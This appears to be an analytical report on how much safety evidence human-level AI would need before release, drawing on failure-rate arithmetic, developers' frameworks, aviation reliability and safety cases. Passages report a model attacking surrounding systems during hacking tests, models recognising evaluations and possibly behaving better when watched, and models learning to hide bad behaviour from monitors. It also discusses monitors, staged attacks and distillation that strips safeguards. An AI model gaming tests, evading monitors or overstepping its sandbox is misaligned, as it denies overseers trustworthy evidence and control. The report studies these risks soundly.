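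Critics doubt that companies would let such a law constrain them. thezvi says that Anthropic has already written one safety framework to satisfy California's AI law while keeping its own separate policy, and fears that developers could do the same with mandatory risk reports. Tech Trenches compares Amodei's public plan with a draft bill, leaked in October, that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and it would need to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. A developer could leave much of its safety work unfinished without creating a risk that meets this threshold.

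Another objection is that a regulator with the power to stop AI could abuse that power. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complained that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. Established companies might also help write rules that smaller competitors couldn't afford to follow.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently rather than impose a waiting period, Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports. Such a ban could leave a human-level system legal while preventing its successors. When Amodei proposed his speed limit, it had no published bill text, sponsor or committee. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, as Parekh notes in the newsletter post *AI* (2026), but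 any bill they passed would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house.

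## Why the required standard rises for human-level systems

Companies already sell models that make many mistakes. If a human-level system had to meet only today's release standard, it might need little extra safety work. The argument for a long delay therefore depends on whether the standard rises as systems become more capable, and there are several separate reasons to expect that it will.

### What changes at human level

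A mistake by a more capable system can do more damage. When a chatbot gets a date wrong, a student loses a mark. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the company's best models as too weak to pose severe risks in biology or cybersecurity, even without safeguards. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes expert tests in which GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened one file. A model with that skill could break into a bank if it ignored a restriction.

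People also check less of the work as systems act for longer on their own. Suppose a system gets one task in 100 wrong and reviewers catch 95% of the errors, leaving one finished task in 2,000 wrong. If the company removes the reviewers, the system must make one-twentieth as many errors to deliver work of the same quality.

Automated monitoring can replace some of this checking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every step of its output during training and testing. The detectors pass anything suspicious to more thorough AI investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, it expects them to pause the activity. An agent that took 100 actions a minute could take 6,000 in that hour. For released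 versions of Astra, OpenAI added monitors that can stop suspicious activity automatically.

Every copy of a model also has the same flaws. If 1,000 hospitals each have a 1% chance of losing their scheduling system in a given year, and the failures are independent, about ten hospitals lose it at different times and their neighbours can take the patients. If all 1,000 use the same model with a hidden fault, there might be a 99% chance that nothing happens and a 1% chance that they all fail together. The average is ten failures a year either way, but the shared fault could paralyse a whole country's hospitals. Ordinary software already has this weakness. In July 2024, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

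An airline can reverse a mistaken refund, but some harm, such as the wide spread of a virus, cannot be undone. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) therefore makes separate arguments about reversible and irreversible threats. Even a 1% chance of permanent harm each year adds up to a 26% chance over 30 years.

More capable models are also more valuable to people with bad intentions, who will try harder to misuse them. Suppose a safeguard stops 99.9% of attempts to get help with a weapon. Someone who tries once will almost certainly fail, but 1,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. A safeguard that is good enough for one model may therefore be inadequate for a more capable model that more criminals want to use.

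Anthropic has long paid outsiders to find ways around its safeguards, but its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* warn that future attackers may be more sophisticated than this method can simulate. The company therefore set out to build its own system that could match hundreds of these outsiders combined at finding weaknesses. It reported in October 2026 that it had succeeded, and it hopes the system will help it stay ahead of even state-sponsored teams.

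An attacker might also use distillation to copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that the model's private reasoning is especially useful for this. In an internal test, simulated attackers recovered that reasoning in 54% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2% against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

Finally, a flaw in a system that does AI research can outlast the system. If the system writes the safety tests for its successor and omits an important case, the successor may pass with an undetected fault and then write the next tests with the same gap. Withdrawing the original model would not repair the later ones. According to The Straits Times, Amodei says that models cannot yet build their successors without people but might be able to in the near future. Mathur reports that Anthropic now assesses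 whether a major advance in its algorithms is safe and easy to monitor before using it in training.

### The failure-rate arithmetic

Growing use alone could raise the standard enormously. Call an action consequential if it could do serious damage when it goes wrong, such as a large payment or a change to a hospital's drug orders. Then:

expected severe failures a year = consequential actions a year × chance of severe failure per action

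The highest acceptable failure rate is the number of failures society will tolerate divided by the number of actions. The figures below are illustrative, not estimates of real use or tolerance.

| Consequential actions a year | Severe failures tolerated a year | Highest acceptable failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10 | 1 in 1 million |
| 100 billion | 10 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 100 billion, with each failure 100 times as harmful | 0.1 | 1 in 1 trillion |

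Ten thousand agents that each took 1,000 consequential actions a year would take 10 million in total. A million agents that each took 100,000, or about 270 a day, would take 100 billion. Even if the individual actions were the same, keeping the number of failures constant would require a failure rate 10,000 times lower, or four more nines of reliability. If each failure also did 100 times as much harm, keeping the total harm constant would require another two.

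If each nine took 13 to 19 months, the range calculated earlier for a four-month doubling time, four nines would take roughly four to six years. But the 13-to-19-month range is for ordinary task failures, and a developer can prevent many severe failures without making the model more reliable, for example by requiring a person to approve every large payment.

Several safeguards together can also meet a limit that none could meet alone. Suppose the model attempts something dangerous once in 100,000 actions, a monitor misses one such attempt in 1,000, and a human approver misses one in 100. If these failures are independent, harm occurs once in 10 billion actions. Harm occurs more often if the monitor and the approver tend to miss the same attempts.

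The weakest assumption in the table is that society tolerates the same number of failures however much it uses the system. Americans accept about 40,000 road deaths a year because driving is useful, and they would probably accept fewer if they drove much less. If tolerance grew as fast as AI use, the allowed failure rate per action would not change. If use grew 10,000-fold and tolerance 100-fold, the allowed rate would fall from one in a million to one in 100 million.

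This objection holds for accidents that hurt a few people at a time, but not for failures that could each kill millions, because ten of those a year would be unacceptable however much useful office work the systems did. The arithmetic therefore most strongly supports a much higher standard where the possible harm is greatest.

### What developers' policies require

OpenAI's framework has two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas.

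| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps someone with basic training create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably protected targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal |
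| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research, or sustains progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months |

At the High capability level, OpenAI requires security controls while it develops the model. For biology and cybersecurity, it also requires strong misuse safeguards before release, and for cybersecurity it requires protection against misalignment before large-scale internal use. At the Critical level, it requires safeguards during development even if it never plans to release the model.

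But the 2025 framework does not specify those safeguards. It requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until the company has worked them out. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, also points out this gap and argues that the framework is a weak commitment because it leaves open how much assurance the safeguards must provide.

OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 7 August 2026 it decided that Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity, and on 18 August it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached Critical and judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release.

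According to OpenAI's announcement, safeguards had to stop both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. OpenAI also reported that, in a set of attempts to get around cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it did not say what score would have been too low. The safeguards may have been good enough, but a forecaster reading the 2025 framework could not have predicted how much work they would take.

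The standard can also fall. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

Since September, OpenAI has added requirements at earlier stages. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes protections that change as access widens. Researchers first confine the model to an isolated environment, then test its alignment and watch it closely during internal use, and finally protect against misuse and misalignment at the scale of a public release.

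Anthropic divides the risk of chemical and biological weapons into help with known weapons (CB-1) and help with new ones (CB-2). It uses classifiers, among other protections, to prevent this misuse. Reaching a higher level does not automatically stop development, because version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the promise to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate.

Anthropic also has thresholds for automated AI research. Its August *Risk Report* announced changes to these and to the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Revising thresholds may make them clearer or more accurate, but it also makes it harder to tell whether the standard has risen.

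The same report relies on verbal estimates of risk. It rates severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and is unknown to Anthropic, as "very unlikely". If such misalignment existed, it rates Anthropic as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Most of the reassurance therefore comes from the belief that the models are not misaligned in this way. That belief might be reasonable for today's models, but it would be much less reassuring for a system better at hiding its aims.

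The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. It requires a safety case before external release and, for models that could greatly speed up AI research, before large-scale internal use too. It also recommends stronger protection against theft as the danger grows, using a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND: level 2 for dangerous help with biological weapons, level 3 for models that substantially speed up AI research, and level 4 for models that can fully automate it. For models that can reason about undermining human control in ways that people can't monitor, the framework leaves the necessary measures to further research.

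### The standards for aircraft and nuclear plants

None of the three policies sets a maximum failure rate, but regulators of aircraft and nuclear power do. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets stricter limits on aircraft system failures with worse consequences.

| Severity of an aircraft system failure | Limit for each failure |
|---|---|
| Major: much less margin for safety, possibly with injuries | About 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
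| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic: usually many deaths and the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion flight hours |

Regulators derived the figure of one in a billion per flight hour from a total for the whole aircraft. Serious accidents had been happening about once per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic system failures, so they divided that rate by 100 to get the figure for each.

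The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for serious damage to a reactor's core is one case in 10,000 years of operation. For a large early release of radioactive material, the benchmark is one in 100,000 years, or about one in 880 million hours, which is close to the FAA's limit for a single catastrophic failure. Both benchmarks support a broader goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death.

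The illustrative limit for AI, one severe failure in 10 billion actions, is similar. For an agent that takes ten consequential actions an hour, it equals one severe failure in a billion hours. Engineers already design to that standard when a failure could kill hundreds of people, though it may seem absurdly strict beside today's models.

The comparison has limits because an aircraft system does a narrow job and engineers understand how its parts fail. OpenAI treats safety cases as a long-term aspiration and says they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

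The FAA also forbids designs in which a single failure, however unlikely, could cause a catastrophe. A developer that used the same model as both the agent and its monitor could break this principle, because one blind spot might make both fail. The problem could become more common, since OpenAI expects models to soon do most security work, including defending against other models.

Nuclear power shows how much a shared cause can matter. Five commercial reactors have suffered major core meltdowns in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. Three of the five were at Fukushima, where one tsunami cut off their power. The comparison with the American benchmark is rough, because the plants had different designs and regulators. But anyone who assumed that the three Fukushima reactors would fail independently would have badly underestimated the chance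 of losing them together.

### Safety tax functions

A rising standard need not cause a long delay if the extra safety work is cheap. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, offers a way to think about this by plotting how much safety work a technology needs at each level of capability. He measures both safety and capability by the total investment that goes into them, so that:

safety tax = total safety investment needed ÷ total capability investment

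A 10% tax means developers must spend $10 on safety for every $100 they spend on capabilities. How the tax changes as capabilities improve depends on the problem. This table uses invented numbers to show some possible patterns.

| Kind of safety problem | Tax at 100 units of capability investment | At 1,000 units | At 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved once, for a total of 50 units | 50% | 5% | 0.5% |
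| Grows in step with capability | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Grows faster than capability | 10% | 30% | 90% |

Fire-resistant building materials solve a problem once, because builders can keep using them even in much larger buildings. Computer security needs continuing work because new software brings new weaknesses. Most technologies need some one-time work and some continuing work. OpenAI's work to isolate its training systems was partly one-time. Its monitoring is continuing, and the company estimates that it takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models.

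Making a model safer can also reduce its performance. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain of OpenAI described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised scope and stopping it from giving up too easily. GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models but did not stay within scope reliably enough.

Cotton-Barratt thinks the height of the peak matters most for whether developers can agree to meet the required tax, followed by how suddenly the peak arrives, how long it lasts, and how high the tax remains in the long run. A sudden peak is especially likely to cause a delay. Suppose a developer has put 100 units of work into capability and ten into safety, which meets a required tax of 10%. It then builds a model that brings its totals to 200 units for capability and 20 for safety, but the required tax at that level is 30%, or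 60 units. If it can do ten units of safety work a month, the missing 40 will take four months. It could have avoided the delay by anticipating the peak and starting that work earlier.

The required standard may not peak with human-level systems. Cotton-Barratt expects the peak when AI is mildly or moderately superintelligent. A system about as smart as people would have trouble gathering enough resources to threaten humanity on its own, and its developer would have far more power and could watch for the attempt. Long after that stage, researchers may have learned to build safe systems with little effort. If this is right, a human-level system needs a higher standard than today's models but a lower one than its successors.

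That weakens the case for a very long delay at human level, at least for the risk of losing control. It is less reassuring about misuse, because a terrorist can supply the intention and resources the system lacks. It also offers little reassurance if the system is about to help build a superintelligence, because its developer would soon need to do the more demanding safety work.

Safety is also a matter of degree, so Cotton-Barratt replaces the single curve with several, one for each level of acceptable risk. When a problem is well understood, the curves are close together, and a little extra work cuts the risk a great deal. The curves for AI may be far apart because nobody knows how hard the problem is, in which case accepting a 1% risk instead of 0.1% might save years. If competition fixes the safety tax at 10%, the same curves show how much risk remains.

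### Would matching people be enough?

The best objection to a much higher standard is that people make mistakes too. Hospitals employ doctors who sometimes misdiagnose patients, and companies employ accountants who sometimes enter the wrong figure. If a human-level system makes no more mistakes than the person it replaces, and no worse ones, refusing to use it seems to gain nothing and could even do harm. If self-driving cars caused half as many deaths per mile as human drivers, replacing every driver in the United States would save about 20,000 lives a year. A rule that kept the cars off the road until they were almost perfect would mean that many more deaths each year it remained in force.

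One reply is that human errors are less likely to happen all at once. Doctors have different teachers, experience and habits, so one may catch another's mistake, while copies of one model may all make the same mistake about a rare disease. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol very hard hacking exercises without its production safeguards, it tried to attack the surrounding systems instead in 56% of tests. Astra made no such attempts in the same tests. If one employee behaved as Sol did, the problem would be limited to that person, but a company running 10,000 copies of Sol would have it in every copy.

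Copying also makes faults easier to correct. A shared fault is most dangerous before anyone finds it, because afterwards the developer can correct every copy, whereas a hospital has to retrain its doctors one by one.

Speed also makes a given error rate more dangerous. A person who gets one decision in 1,000 wrong and makes 20 a day makes a mistake about every 50 working days. A system with the same error rate that makes 20,000 decisions a day makes about 20 mistakes every day. In August 2012, faulty trading software at the American firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes. A human trader could hardly have placed enough bad orders in that time to lose that much.

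Accountability is also weaker. A careless doctor can lose their job or licence, and fear of this encourages care. A model has no career to lose, and courts can punish only the company that made or used it. A hospital can also suspend one doctor and keep the others working, but if one model does half the hospital's work, managers may hesitate to switch it off even with good evidence of a fault.

Human error rates are also acceptable partly because institutions limit what one person can do. Banks require a second signature on large payments, and laboratories lock away dangerous pathogens. An AI system that matches an employee's error rate is therefore safe enough only if it works under similar limits or its developer provides equally effective safeguards.

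The objection holds for work such as translation, drafting and bookkeeping, where mistakes are usually small, a person can check the result, and the damage can be repaired. It also holds for driving if operators release software updates gradually, so that one bad update can't disable a whole fleet. It fails when an AI runs a power grid without supervision, helps strangers with dangerous biology, or trains the next generation of AI.

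A developer can apply different standards to different uses of the same model. It could release a human-level assistant for office work at something close to today's standard while keeping the most dangerous abilities under much tighter control. OpenAI planned a version of this for Astra, in which it would release the model broadly but initially limit advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers.

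## How long it takes to show that a system is safe

A system can meet a release standard long before anyone can show that it does. Suppose one model causes a serious accident about once in a billion hours of use, and another about once in 10,000 hours. A developer tests each continuously for a month (about 720 hours). The safer model will almost certainly have no accidents, but there is a 93% chance that the other won't either. The developer would probably be unable to tell them apart, even though one causes serious accidents 100,000 times as often.

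The safety delay includes both the time to make the system safe and the time to gather convincing evidence that it is safe. If alignment is easy, gathering the evidence could take up most of the delay.

### What a clean record proves

If a system has a chance p of failing on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

A tester who wants 95% confidence looks for the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

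95% upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a system goes through n trials without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails no more than about 3 ÷ n of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 trials, the limit is 1%. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7 ÷ n, so the tester then needs almost 60% more trials to support the same claim.

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND report (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), uses the same reasoning to calculate how far driverless cars must be driven to show that they are safe. In 2013, American road traffic killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no deadlier, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years. This is the minimum, because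 it assumes no deaths. If the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, measuring their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

Testing works much better for common failures than for rare ones. Reported road injuries were about 70 times as frequent as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that self-driving cars injure people no more often than human drivers do. Google's test cars had already covered about 1.3 million miles by 2015.

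The FAA's limit for a catastrophic aircraft system failure is one in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this limit would take three billion flight hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years for a single aircraft flying continuously.

### Why aviation relies on design evidence

No aircraft maker runs a test that long. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing cannot establish such low failure rates. They also examined two possible shortcuts.

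One approach is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aviation standard. But the last fault would appear so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the answer most of them give. If each version fails independently on one input in a million, at least two fail on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. When researchers ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Showing that joint failures are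 rare enough takes as much testing as showing that a single program is safe.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) also found that combining test results with evidence about design and engineering practice supports stronger claims, but that these still fall short of some real requirements, often by several orders of magnitude. Their 2011 follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that some requirements had become stricter without a matching improvement in the ability to check that systems meet them. The protection system for a proposed British nuclear reactor was required to fail no more than once in a billion demands, which was 100 times stricter than the requirement for the Sizewell B reactor 20 years earlier. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard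 IEC 61508 also acknowledges that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate by statistical testing.

Aviation authorities therefore rely heavily on evidence about how engineers designed and built the software. The DO-178B standard sets 66 objectives for the most critical software, according to AdaCore's *What is DO-178B?*, and they range from planning and design to coding and verification. The FAA has separate reviews for development, verification and final certification.

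*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, an essay by an AI safety researcher who used to work at an engineering firm, explains why this kind of evidence can be convincing. The engineers know exactly what a component has to do and under what conditions, and they understand it well enough to predict its behaviour. They compare test measurements with those predictions, so an unexpected reading reveals a gap in their understanding even if the component passes. The writer's colleagues built a part of the Parker Solar Probe this way, and it worked in the Sun's outer atmosphere even though they could not test it there first.

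Design evidence can still mislead. Large airliners have a good safety record overall, but Strigini (2025) says in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that the hard question is whether a new type will be as safe or will be one of the rare types that kill many passengers before engineers correct the design. Regulators certified the Boeing 737 MAX before two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Strigini also writes, in the 2025 slides *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, that expensive analyses supporting claims that accidents will be very rare are "so often wrong".

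An AI developer has much less design evidence to offer. The essay on high-reliability engineering gives the example of an AI that founds and runs a company, as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. Nobody could specify in advance what it should do, because much of its value would come from ideas nobody had planned. The writer argues that specifying only what it must not do, such as break the law, wouldn't solve the problem, because a capable system could find loopholes in any written list, and nobody knows how to make such a system reliably follow the spirit of even a single rule.

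### Running many copies at once

AI developers can run far more tests than car makers. On a mailing list in December 2025, Derek Jones complained that Kalra and Paddock had assumed only 100 cars. He calculated that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini replied that the RAND report was about whether to allow large numbers of cars onto the roads. A fleet of 100,000 would expose the public to the danger before anyone knew whether the cars were safe enough. Developers can instead test copies of an AI model in a simulated environment, where a serious mistake hurts nobody.

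The table applies the rule of three to the FAA's limits for major, hazardous and catastrophic failures. It uses a cost of $4 an hour, roughly what Chen and colleagues paid to run each of their automated researchers.

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one copy | Time with 100,000 copies | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 3 hours | $1.2 million |
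| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 12.5 days | $120 million |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 3.4 years | $12 billion |

A million copies could finish even the longest test in about four months, but a person or program must also check whether each run succeeded. Littlewood and Strigini point out that once computers make very long tests practical, the main doubt is whether the test set-up and the program that marks the results can be trusted. If that program misses half of all serious failures, the tester needs twice as many runs, but extra runs won't reveal a kind of failure that the program always misses.

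False alarms also take time to investigate. If the marking program wrongly flags one hour of work in 10,000, a three-billion-hour test would produce 300,000 false alarms. Spending ten minutes on each, one person would need almost 30 years to get through them.

Running more copies of an AI system doesn't make a slow fault appear sooner. If a system goes wrong only after managing a company for a year, testers need a year to observe the fault, however many copies they run.

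Testers can sometimes save time by staging dangerous events instead of waiting for them. Recall the model that attempts something dangerous once in 100,000 actions, with a monitor that misses one attempt in 1,000 and a human approver who misses one in 100. If testers wait for harm to happen naturally, they need about 30 billion actions to show that the combined rate is as low as one in 10 billion. They can check each part with far fewer:

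- 300,000 ordinary actions without a dangerous attempt support the claim about the model.
- 3,000 staged attempts without a miss support the claim about the monitor.
- 300 attempts that get past the monitor, all of which the approver stops, support the claim about the approver. At one miss in 1,000, testers would have to stage about 300,000 attempts to get these.

The total is well under a million. The method also accounts for blind spots that the monitor and the approver share, because the approver sees only what the monitor missed. But it works only if the staged attempts resemble those the model would really make.

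All these calculations assume that conditions in use will be like those in the test. Strigini accepts that this is normally wrong but still finds the calculation useful, because a claim that fails even under ideal conditions is certainly too optimistic. An AI developer changes the conditions whenever it updates the model, gives it new tools or sells it to a new kind of customer. Replying to a commenter on *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, its writer compares this to a car that is 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track but might hardly work at all at high speed in cold rain.

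Shah and colleagues think developers can manage such changes by testing their methods on each generation of systems and correcting any false assumptions before the next. They think this is possible because they don't expect large, sudden jumps in ability without a similar jump in computing power or research effort. The essay makes the same objection as MIRI, that a safe test can't reproduce a real chance to take power, and adds that gradual progress doesn't change this.

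This objection is more serious for some planned uses than for others. A human-level assistant that drafts documents for someone to read does almost the same work in a test as in an office, so its test results should carry over well. Test results for a system that runs a business unsupervised for years carry over much less well, because the business and the world around it will change.

### Tests that capable models outgrow

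A language model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and they often measure it by counting mentions of a test in the model's written reasoning. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run.

The increase in the rate of test recognition is more worrying than the 20.6% level itself. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test and behaves as usual when it doesn't. At 20.6%, the developer would need about 26% more tests to get the same amount of evidence. At 99% it would need 100 times as many, and at 100% no amount of testing would help.

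Models may recognise the most important tests most often, because situations in which a model could do enormous damage are hard to simulate realistically. An average across all tests can hide this. Counting how often models mention being tested also misses any recognition that they don't write down.

Many models work through a problem in words before they answer, and testers can also read this reasoning to find out why a model behaved as it did. A model that refuses to cheat because its user wouldn't want it to is more reassuring than one that refuses because someone might notice. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become less informative. If this continues in later models, testers will lose evidence that they can't replace by running more tests of the same kind. Developers will also have to re-examine any safety argument that depends on reading a model's reasoning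 each time they develop a new model.

Shah and colleagues advise caution about using a monitor's verdicts to train a model, because the model might learn to hide bad behaviour rather than stop it. A developer that follows this advice gives up a quick way to improve its test scores but is more likely to keep the monitor useful.

Tests of ability have a different weakness because they run out of hard tasks. To show that a model is too weak to do something dangerous, a developer needs tasks that the model fails. Once the model passes nearly every task in a test, its score is only a lower limit on its ability. For this reason, METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's 50% time horizon was at least 16 hours.

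METR added longer tasks in November, but each increase in difficulty takes time and money. Having three experts each spend 100 hours on one task to establish how long it takes would cost $45,000 at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their researchers. The new tasks will also soon be too short. If horizons double every four months, a test whose longest tasks are four times a model's present horizon will reach its limit in eight months.

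### What goes into a safety case

No single kind of evidence is enough, so a developer has to explain how several kinds fit together. Safety cases do this, and safety-critical industries have long used them, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this model can manage a hospital's appointments with less than a one-in-a-million chance per day of seriously harming a patient". The argument divides this into smaller claims, perhaps that the model rarely makes dangerous changes and that staff will catch the ones it does make. The evidence might include test results, records of how often staff notice planted errors, and a plan for running the hospital if the system fails. Setting out the reasoning this way lets a reviewer accept the test results but reject the assumption that tired staff will be as alert as they were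 in the trial.

Whoever reviews a safety case should have the power to reject it. In the British nuclear industry, the operator writes the safety case and an independent regulator assesses it. AI developers mostly judge their own evidence, although some invite outsiders to examine it. Outside review can be slow compared with the pace of development, as it was when METR reviewed Anthropic's July models.

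OpenAI has proposed requiring safety documents before each frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reviewers could then catch a problem before the model became more capable, but they would have to repeat the work for each run. If each review delayed training by a month, a company that did four runs in a row would lose four months. It could avoid much of this delay by preparing the documents while earlier work was still under way.

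Google DeepMind's 2025 plan, by Shah and colleagues, describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. The developer can argue that the model is unable to do the harm (an "inability" case) or that its safeguards have withstood determined attack (a "red teamed" case). For misalignment, the plan has two lines of defence. The developer tries to train an aligned model, but also limits its access and monitors it closely, as it would an untrusted employee, in case the training failed.

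This table shows how much of such a case a developer could supply today.

| Claim | Evidence available now | What is missing for a human-level system |
|---|---|---|
| The model is too weak to do the harm | Low scores on tests of dangerous abilities | Few claims of this kind will be true of a system that can do most skilled intellectual work |
| Safeguards prevent misuse | How much effort testers need to get past them | A way to convert that effort into an overall level of risk |
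| The weights are secure | Audits and simulated break-ins | Evidence of protection against the most capable states |
| Monitoring would prevent serious harm by a misaligned model | Results from staged attempts | Overseers who can understand all of the system's work |
| The model is aligned | Good behaviour in tests and in use | Evidence that it will behave well when it has a real chance to gain power |

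A developer could probably make a reasonable case from the middle column for a human-level office assistant that has limited access and whose user checks its work. It could not do so for a system that runs critical infrastructure unsupervised or designs its own successor, because the case for those uses depends heavily on the missing evidence.

Combining claims also reduces confidence. If a safety case depends on five claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true could be as low as 75%. A developer can improve on this by having the claims back each other up, so that monitoring still prevents disaster if the alignment claim is wrong. But the monitoring and alignment claims must not depend on the same doubtful assumption.

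### Could interpretability shorten the proof?

Interpretability research examines a model's internal activity to try to work out how the model produces its behaviour. It could give AI developers some of the design evidence that aircraft engineers already have, and so reduce the testing they need. Strigini stresses that the confidence people can have in a system after a period of safe operation depends heavily on the confidence they could have in it beforehand.

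Suppose a model might have a hidden flaw that would cause a disaster about once in a million hours of realistic testing, and its developer wants to be 99.5% sure the flaw is absent. The amount of failure-free testing the developer needs depends on how likely the flaw seemed before testing.

| Chance of the flaw before testing | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5.3 million |
| 10% | 3.1 million |
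| 1% | 0.7 million |

Suppose an interpretability tool detects the flaw in 95% of the models that have it and gives a false alarm for 5% of those that don't. If the chance of the flaw is initially 10%, a clean result reduces it to about 0.6%, which is almost as reassuring as three million hours of testing. If a model recognises tests, its good behaviour in them is weaker evidence, so the tool would be even more useful.

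The developer would first have to show that the tool works. The developer could train models with known flaws and ask a separate team to find them using the tool. By the rule of three, the team would have to find the flaw in about 60 models in a row to show with 95% confidence that the tool misses no more than 5% of such flaws. With small models, that might take weeks. But planted flaws may be easier to find than flaws that develop on their own, and a tool that works on a small model may fail on a much larger one.

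Nobody has yet shown that a tool can detect misalignment this reliably in the largest models. Shah and colleagues treat interpretability as a way to strengthen other protections. Present evidence suggests it could shorten testing for particular, well-understood flaws. To replace most of the testing for a human-level system, it would also have to reveal flaws that nobody had thought to look for.

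## What the release delays from 2022 to 2026 show

No developer has yet waited for evidence as strong as a human-level system might need. The delays since 2022 show how long companies were willing to wait for weaker models to meet lower standards. The dates in the table come from OpenAI and Anthropic, except for the shortened testing of 2025, which the Financial Times reported, and the planned launch date of GPT-6.1 Astra, which the Wall Street Journal reported. The last four rows are halts in training.

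| Model or training run | Start and end | Length | Stated cause | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 to 14 March 2023 | 6½ to 7½ months | Testing, alignment and safeguards | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's o3 | April 2025 | Under a week for some testers | No delay; OpenAI shortened its tests | Financial Times |
| Claude Opus 4 | Released 22 May 2025 | No announced delay | New protections were ready at launch | Anthropic |
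| OpenAI's open-weight model | Mid-July to 5 August 2025 | About three weeks | Extra safety tests | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos | February to June 2026 | About four months | Misuse: cyber safeguards not ready | Anthropic |
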